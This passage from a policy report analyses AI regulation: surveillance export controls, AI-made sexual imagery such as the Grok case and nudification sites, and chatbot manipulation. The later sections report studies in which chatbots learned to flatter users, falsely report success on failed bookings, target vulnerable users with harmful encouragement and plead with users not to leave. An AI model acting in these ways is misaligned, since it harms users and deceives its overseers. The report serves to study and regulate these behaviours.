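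2. If it learns that the buyer intends to use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, it must tell its national authority.
3. The authority decides whether to require a licence. It can also demand one on its own initiative if it believes the item may be meant for such a use.

An exporter that investigates carelessly may never learn anything it has to report. National governments also make the licensing decisions, and some are stricter than others. Greece confirmed in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Predator, spyware that takes over phones, to Madagascar. In Germany, by contrast, prosecutors in 2023 charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. That sale took place under older EU rules, and the prosecutors began investigating only after campaigners filed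 a complaint.

The EU regulation would probably not have stopped the Azure project. Ordinary cloud storage is not specially designed for covert surveillance, and the recordings were coming into the Netherlands.

### Who can detect a breach and who can act

| Control | Who can detect a breach | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier, from its own records; staff and journalists | The supplier, by ending the service | The customer changes supplier, or runs the model where the supplier has no access |
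| Export rules | The exporting country's authorities, and exporters that investigate their buyers | Licensing officials, prosecutors and courts, mainly against the exporter | The buyer uses a subsidiary, rents the chips or already has the equipment |
| Domestic law | Courts, parliamentary committees and official inspectors with access to secret records; whistleblowers | Courts, regulators and the legislature | The surveillance stays secret, or the law exempts it |

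Of these controls, only domestic law can be used to order the surveilling agency itself to stop, but someone first has to find out about the surveillance. In February 2013, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-intelligence law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that programme unlawful, and Congress ended it.

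Governments often exempt their own security work from new rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. To close the gap Anthropic described, a legislature could require a warrant before an agency buys or analyses citizens' data in bulk, and give an independent inspector access to the agency's systems, including the requests that Anthropic could not see.

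Another country's law can sometimes help people whom the surveilling state's law does not protect. A data-protection authority can order a company on its territory to hand over records, so it can investigate further than Microsoft allowed itself to. +972 Magazine reported that in 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Israel's contracts with Amazon and Google avoid much of that risk because both companies agreed to build data centres in Israel.

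## Preventing AI-made sexual abuse imagery

A gaming graphics card can make these images in seconds, so controls on computing power do almost nothing to prevent them. Lawmakers have instead targeted the people who make the images, the companies that supply the tools, and the sites that host or spread them. Until recently, most laws applied only once an image had been shared.

### How the images became easy to make

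Faking a convincing nude once took hours and some skill with editing software. In 2019 an app called DeepNude automated the job, often badly, and its maker withdrew it within days. Image generators have become much better since then. They learn what bodies, clothes and light look like by training on huge numbers of captioned pictures, and current ones can change one part of a photograph from a written instruction while leaving the face and background unchanged. The same function has ordinary commercial uses, such as showing a shop's customers a coat in another colour.

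From 2022, open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion let people make this imagery on home computers, and app makers then built simple websites around them. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a typical site requires an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few pictures are free. Even children can use these sites, and some have used them on classmates.

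Developers have also trained models on images of child abuse without knowing it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand known abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of web pictures that developers had used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Developers have to remove such images, but a model can still produce abuse imagery by combining what it learned from separate, lawful pictures.

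### What the child-abuse counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity whose analysts check whether material breaks UK law. It confirmed 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, and put nearly two-thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The count is a minimum because analysts cannot see what people keep on their own computers. Part of the rise is due to improvements in video generators that year.

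In 2024, the American clearing house NCMEC received about 67,000 reports with some link to generative AI. In 2025 it received more than a million. The great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images while scanning material collected to train its models. Most of those images were not made by AI, so the NCMEC total is a poor measure of how many images people are generating and is not comparable with the IWF's.

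### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it in a few words to alter photographs of real people, including children. The altered images showed them undressed, in sexual poses and sometimes being physically hurt, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Grok posted many of these images publicly on X.

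The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had publicly posted on X, and used AI to help classify them (MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026)). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, were sexualised. With a sample this large, the margin of error in the total is only about 30,000 images.

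CCDH's definition of a sexualised image affects the estimate far more than sampling error does. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. It did not assess whether the people shown had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The 3 million therefore include some images that were harmless or that users had made of themselves, but exclude all images generated privately.

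CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This estimate is based on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be more than 1,600 a day. Vergnolle's claim of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse goes further than the evidence, because a picture of a child in swimwear may count as sexualised without meeting the legal definition of abuse material.

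Making these images required little hardware. At the earlier estimate of 10^15 FLOP per image, a dozen H100s at 40% utilisation could have made all 4.6 million in 11 days. If each image needed ten times as much compute, finishing in the same time would have taken about 120 H100s, still far below the 758 in the US rule on remote access.

#### What the company and the regulators did

X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, although the company controlled the tool and could have blocked the requests. Particle.news reports that later in January, X and xAI limited the image tools to paying users, added technical barriers, blocked the feature in places where it was illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Charging for the tool makes users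 easier to identify but does not stop them from making illegal images.

X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still generated images of real people undressed, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

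Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok. The European Commission, the British media regulator Ofcom, and the British and Irish data-protection authorities opened formal investigations (Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*). Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). The Commission's case falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

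Progress since then has been slow. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and in December Vergnolle described the Commission's case as a test the EU had yet to pass. She asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Grok case supports enforcement, because X is a large, identifiable company that already had a duty to reduce such risks. The argument is weaker for small nudification sites, which the act's strongest duties do not cover.

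### The EU ban

The European Parliament approved a ban on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament Research. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, and adds two practices to Article 5, the act's list of prohibited uses. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. It also prohibits systems that produce child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it. For that material, consent is irrelevant and the child need not be identifiable.

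An adult's consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must cover the particular image. A woman who posts a holiday photograph, or a model who agrees to an edited swimsuit picture, has not consented to a nude version. Someone who uploads a photograph of another person cannot consent on that person's behalf.

What a company or user must do depends on their role:

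- A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the EU market or into service, may not supply one intended to make such material.
- A provider of any other system breaks the ban if two things are true. The material must be a foreseeable and reproducible result that a user can get without significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system under their own authority, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material. Accidental results do not count.

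The regulation's introductory recitals list possible safeguards. Before release, a developer can clean the training data and train the model to refuse. While the system is running, filters can check requests and generated images, and the provider can look for accounts that repeatedly try to bypass them. The provider also needs a way to receive complaints and must correct misuse that it observes or others report. The measures should match the state of the art and prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

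The ban does not cover images that expose no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of the 3 million Grok pictures, such as those of women in bikinis, would therefore have been legal under Article 5, though data-protection or other laws might still apply. X's own rule is stricter because it forbids editing images to put people in revealing clothes.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount is the maximum for large companies, and the lower amount is the maximum for small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which it could treat as a cost of doing business unless authorities also shut it down.

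The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before the guidelines are final.

### Three kinds of tool

#### A general image model

Suppose a company offers a model that edits images such as family photographs and product pictures. It was not intended to undress people, so its legality depends on its safeguards. An inspector would try plain requests, then common tricks for getting round a filter, and repeat each attempt often enough to see whether a failure is reproducible.

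A provider is clearly responsible if its service undresses anyone on request. Responsibility is harder to judge when the safeguards usually work. If one attempt in 10,000 gets through and users make 5 million attempts a year, the service produces 500 abusive images a year. The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block such requests but that users can still get round the blocks, so even companies that make a serious effort cannot be sure they comply.

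Users may be harder to hold liable than companies, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A pupil who uses AI to make a nude image of a classmate for his own amusement is therefore probably outside the ban on use and falls under national criminal law, which varies. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing such images, but doesn't require them to criminalise making one without publishing it.

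#### A dedicated nudification app

The easiest case legally is an app made to undress people in photographs, because that purpose makes its provider responsible. Under the recitals, a service that makes intimate images of people who consent could still be allowed, but it must have a reliable way to collect and prove that consent.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. They had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up where users confirmed they had consent, which depends on users telling the truth.

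Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites asked for no proof of consent before starting, but the test does not prove that they broke the law, because the picture showed no identifiable person. The finding about access also covers only the first day, which is too early to judge enforcement.

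Finding the operator is often harder than proving the offence. A site may belong to a shell company abroad and reappear at a new address a week after a court blocks it. The companies it depends on are easier to find. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. The Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. Removing the apps from stores and search results would mainly stop casual users.

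#### A downloaded model that a user alters

With a downloadable model, up to four parties could share the blame: the original developer, the person who altered the model, the site that hosts the altered version and the person who uses it.

The person who altered the model is the clearest target. Köver explains that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as their own new system. Holding them responsible works if they publish the altered model under their real name or sell access to it. If they keep it on their own computer, the exclusion for personal use may protect them from the EU ban, and nobody is likely to find out anyway.

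The original developer's position depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Retraining a model for weeks would surely qualify, but it is unclear whether spending a minute loading a small file prepared by somebody else would. If no modification is necessary, the developer has a weaker defence. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman from a plain prompt. Only 3% had any moderation.

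Article 5 bans AI systems, but a set of weights without an interface may legally be only a model. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which Alibaba released with open weights. The site is clearly the provider of the nudification system, but it is much less certain whether Alibaba has any responsibility. The recitals say only that corrective measures should take account of how a developer released its system.

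Hosting sites have to act once they learn of illegal content, but they cannot tell what a model file is for by looking at it, as they can with an image. A site can reasonably remove a file whose description advertises undressing people in photos, but it would have to run a general-purpose image editor to discover that the editor does the same thing.

### The American and British laws

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, deals with publication. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must also run a removal procedure:

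1. The victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states that they did not consent to its publication.
2. The platform removes the image within 48 hours.
3. It makes reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.
4. If it fails to comply, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against it.

The deadline gives victims something definite to enforce, but the 48 hours begin only when they find the image and report it, and a fake nude can reach a whole school in an afternoon. The law also does not make it a crime to supply a nudification tool.

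British law covers more of the steps involved in producing this imagery. Since February 2026, it has been an offence to create, or ask someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if nobody shares it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Because possession is itself a crime, police can act against someone who has an altered model before they can prove that he used it. Ministers said in January 2026 that they would use the same legislation to ban nudification tools.

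| Target | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | Article 5 covers professional use for this purpose; national criminal law covers private users, with differences between countries | The Take It Down Act does not cover making alone; other federal law covers child abuse images | A crime for images of adults and of children |
| Supplying the tool | Banned if it is intended for this purpose or lacks adequate safeguards | Not covered by the Take It Down Act | A crime for tools designed to make child abuse images |
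| Hosting or sharing | Platforms must act on illegal content, with no fixed deadline | Knowing publication is a crime; removal within 48 hours of a request | Sharing is a crime; removal within 48 hours |

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, criticise the EU for having no such deadline, but they object mainly that removal comes too late and depends on victims finding the images themselves. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The 46 women are about one in six of the women members, but the count includes old search records and pages that may never have held an image. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time of the search.

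Another 22 appeared on what the study calls gateway sites, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait and biography. These sites don't supply the tool or host fake images, so they fit no row of the table. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover them. They also want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register website addresses to check whom they serve. Checks by payment companies would be particularly useful, since a nudification business needs a way to collect money.

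Platforms can share digital fingerprints of existing images and block matching copies. This spares victims from reporting the same picture to one site after another, but it does not stop new pictures. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Objections to the new rules

#### The standards are vague

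A small developer may struggle to tell whether its safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", or how much they must reduce the risk to count as "sufficient". It could face a large fine for guessing wrong, while a company like Google can afford lawyers and a testing team. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group cited by Köver, similarly warns against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse.

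Defenders of the regulation's flexible wording reply that a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date, and that companies could satisfy it without stopping much abuse. The regulation also takes account of the particular system and does not hold the original developer responsible for every alteration. These are good reasons for flexible wording, but companies still need to know what is expected of them. The final guidelines could describe a standard test, set a maximum failure rate, and give examples of significant and insignificant modifications, so that developers know what to measure before release.

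#### The rules could block lawful images

A filter strict enough to stop nearly all abuse will also block some medical drawings, classical nudes and swimwear advertisements. The regulation punishes providers only for blocking too little, so the cautious choice is to refuse anything doubtful. The American removal rule creates a similar incentive, because platforms may be penalised for leaving up an unlawful image but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith.

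The EU ban is fairly narrow. It allows cartoonish depictions, realistic nudes of people who don't exist, intimate images made with consent, and medical uses. An artist can draw a prime minister naked in an obvious caricature, but a realistic fake nude is banned even if the artist means it as satire, because the text has no exception for that. This seems a reasonable limit, since the satirist has other ways to make the point and the victim cannot undo a convincing fake. Overblocking is the more serious problem in practice, and letting users appeal to a person at the company would correct many of the mistakes.

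#### Testing could itself be illegal

A provider needs to know whether its model can produce child abuse images, but in many countries generating one as a test is a crime. Under the EU regulation, the ban should not prevent such tests where national law recognises a defence for them, but this does not protect testers in countries without that defence. In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing approved AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability, which would give them legal certainty while keeping the permission narrow.

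For images of adults, researchers can use volunteers who have properly consented. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either to see fully how nudification sites process photographs or to have a legal safe harbour for tests with donated real images. The safe harbour would be easier to apply to a site whose operator will not cooperate. It needs strict rules on who may test and how soon they must delete the results, since the volunteers would be sending their photographs to businesses that have an incentive to keep them.

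#### The ban stops at the border

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but objects that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for reviewing Article 5. Supporters can answer that the tools were spreading quickly. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Kitson (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead Parliament's work on the law, as saying that victims had been left to seek a remedy afterwards and that the EU was now "stopping it at source".

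EDRi also points out that companies are still allowed to export AI systems that are prohibited within the EU. A firm in Berlin could build a nudification tool and sell it only to customers abroad, one of whom might use it on a photograph of a woman in Berlin. An export ban would prohibit European firms from making such sales, but most nudification sites could operate from outside the EU.

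## Protecting people from manipulation by AI systems

A manipulative chatbot harms its own user, who opened the app willingly and may enjoy it, whereas a fake nude image usually harms someone with no connection to the app that made it, such as a classmate. The chatbot company can read every message, so it could notice the harm early, but it often earns more the longer the user stays. Chip controls don't help because a companion app needs so few chips. Useful controls apply to how the company trains and designs the chatbot.

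### How a chatbot learns to exploit people

A company can train a chatbot on its users' reactions:

1. The chatbot talks to users, and the company stores the conversations.
2. The company scores each answer. It may count thumbs up and thumbs down, or measure engagement, for example whether the user wrote back.
3. Training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.
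4. The new version talks to users, and the cycle starts again.

The score doesn't show why a user reacted well, so training can strengthen guilt-inducing replies along with helpful ones.

Companies have used predicted engagement and user ratings to shape what chatbots say to real users. Researchers at Chai, which makes a companion app, reported in 2023 that choosing the responses predicted to be most engaging lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

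In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on feedback from other language models playing the users. After a few rounds of training, a chatbot therapist encouraged users to give in to temptations they had described, such as drugs or violence, and a booking assistant falsely reported success when its booking tool failed.

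The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users vulnerable, meaning these users gave good feedback for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background details. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice.

A small calculation shows why training leads there. Suppose honest advice pleases 70% of ordinary users and 40% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average approval is:

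- 69.4% if the chatbot is honest with everyone (0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 40%)
- 11.6% if it encourages everyone (0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%)
- 70.4% if it encourages only the vulnerable (0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90%)

Targeting the vulnerable gains one percentage point, and training favours even a small gain. A manager would see only that satisfaction had gone up.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem, as the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

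All of these users were simulated, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's withdrawn update shows that user feedback can push a commercial model towards flattery, but not that it can lead one to single out vulnerable people, which is the more worrying part of the laboratory result.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, so the company knows when they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app.

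Five of the six companion apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of the 1,000 farewells they received. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and gave no manipulative replies, so a companion app can work without them.

The audit doesn't show what caused the replies. Training on engagement could have produced them, but so could an instruction from the company or a clingy character that a user wrote. Chai had published its work on engagement and still had the lowest rate of the five.

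To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other adults read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
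|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint produced about 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained part of the extra messages that all the tactics produced, but enjoyment explained none of them. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed to be polite.

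Part of the difference arises because the hint, which invites a question, was compared with "goodbye", which ends the conversation. The extra time was also under a minute and a half. The most useful finding for a regulator is that people said they would abandon an app that grabbed or pleaded, but not one that used the hint (last column). Competition may therefore remove the crude tactics and leave the most effective one.

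### Evidence on minors and on harm

Those experiments show that a manipulative reply causes adults to stay longer, but not that it damages anyone's health. They also included no minors, but when the non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

Most evidence of harm is correlational. StateScoop reported on an MIT Media Lab study which found that people who used chatbots more each day were lonelier and more dependent on them. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it, so heavy use may have caused loneliness or resulted from it. In an earlier experiment by De Freitas and others, however, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness.

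Individual cases are more alarming but can't show how common the harm is. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother said he had used it day and night and had told it he was considering suicide. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents blame the chatbot. Chat records can show what a chatbot wrote and what its operator could have noticed, but not whether a child would have lived without the chatbot.

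A better study would randomly give some users a plain goodbye and others the app's usual reply, then compare the two groups' sleep and mood after several months. Companies already run experiments like this to increase engagement. Because exposing teenagers to manipulation for a study would be unethical, researchers could instead ask a company to remove it for half of its young users.

### The EU's two bans

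Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which now also contains the nudification ban, has two prohibitions that apply here. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation of anyone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
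- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

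There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whether or not they use a manipulative or deceptive technique. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but it doesn't mention informed decisions. Someone protecting a child therefore doesn't have to show that the system hid anything or tricked the child.

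The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission's guidelines cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or by gaming human feedback, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce likely harm. A company that rewards its system for engagement and never tests for manipulation would struggle to qualify for this exception.

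The guidelines don't bind courts, and they recommend reading the bans narrowly because the fines are high. They leave lawful persuasion outside the bans, along with manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm.

### A companion app that pleads with a 15-year-old

Suppose a lonely girl of 15 talks to a companion app every evening. At 11 p.m. she tells it she is going to bed. The app replies that it will be all alone and begs her to stay, and she stays until 1 a.m. This happens on most school nights for three months. Her marks fall, and she stops seeing friends.

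When an app pleads with a teenage girl to stay online, her age counts as a vulnerability. The company may answer that the app pleads with adults in the same words. An authority could then check the company's records to see whether pleading keeps teenagers online longer than adults. If it doesn't, the authority can still use Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act by treating the pleading as a manipulative technique. This ban can apply even if the girl knows what the app is doing, because it also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

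To show that manipulation distorted a person's behaviour, authorities usually have to guess what the person would have done without it. Here the girl wrote it down before the app replied. Comparing her usual nights with nights when the app just said goodnight would give further evidence.

One late night isn't **significant harm**, but losing two hours of sleep on most school nights for months probably is, at least once it affects her health or schooling. The authority can act before such harm happens if it is reasonably likely.

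The company will say that she turned to the app because she was already lonely. This is a serious answer to a claim that the app caused depression, but a weaker one to a claim about lost sleep, which follows directly from chatting until one in the morning. An authority would do better to build its case on sleep and school than on her state of mind.

The bans would therefore probably cover this app, although no court has decided such a case. They would not cover most of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, because a single plea that delays an adult by a minute does no significant harm.

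### Who enforces the bans

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so the girl's parents or a campaign group could start a case. If the practice affects several countries, the authorities must inform each other and the Commission, which can decide whether it is prohibited. The maximum fines are the same as for nudification.

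The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them have applied only since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said in May that countries were still appointing their authorities, nine months after the deadline. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, mainly because nobody had experience enforcing it.

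There appears to be no public case yet under either manipulation ban. The Danish regulator has finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in industries including telemarketing, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation concerning OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers those incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

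### Rules about design

Proving that a chatbot harmed a particular child takes time and may require reading months of the child's private conversations. A legislature can avoid the need for such proof by regulating what chatbots may do.

The California Legislature's first attempt, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), was modest. Since January 2026, it has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexual content. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do, or encouraging more use. Legislators dropped that duty, so the law does not address chatbots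 that plead with users to stay. In 2025 the governor also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms.

The second law goes much further. The legislature passed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

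- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- claiming to have feelings, or expressing romantic interest
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- flattering the child excessively

By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, with notifications and long-term memory off. Only a parent can change these settings.

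The company behind the girl's app would clearly risk penalties under Adam's Law. A prosecutor would need to show that the company had no reasonable measures against such replies, but not that the girl was harmed. The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If the app sent pleading replies to 10,000 Californian children, one violation per child could cost the company up to $50 million if the violations were negligent, or $150 million if they were intentional. Families can sue too, but only if the child suffered actual harm.

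Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. The new law appears to delete SB 243's rules for known minors six months earlier, which would leave a gap in the first half of 2027.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services. The draft would have required providers of emotional companionship to make it easy to leave and to end the conversation promptly when a user asked. Providers would also have had to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to pause after two hours. The duty to let users leave is easy to test and protects adults as well, whereas watching for dependence means analysing every user's emotions.

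| Rule | Who is protected | What it says about keeping users talking | Proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Everyone under (a); specific vulnerable groups under (b) | Banned if it distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely | Actual or likely harm |
| California, SB 243 | All users, with more duties for known minors | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Needed for a private lawsuit |
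| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s | Measures against discouraging breaks; daily time limits | Needed only when a family sues |
| China, draft of December 2025 | All users, with more duties for minors | Must let users leave; reminder after two hours | Not needed |

Companies have tried to narrow these laws. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology firms are seeking state rules that exempt some of their key products. In April 2026, a business coalition led by CalChamber objected in its *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) that "harm" in the California bill was hard to define. At the time, the bill covered psychological harm that was "severe or reasonably foreseeable". The final law says "severe and reasonably foreseeable", which excludes foreseeable harm that is not severe.

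#### Regulators and courts in the United States

The US has no federal law specifically for companion chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companions for harm to children, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

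Families have sued without waiting for new laws. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and Google in 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, which may show what they knew about their products' effects. But families usually sue after the harm has happened, and a settlement doesn't determine whether the product caused it.

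In response to this pressure, Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. The restriction works only if the company can identify those users.

### Checking a user's age

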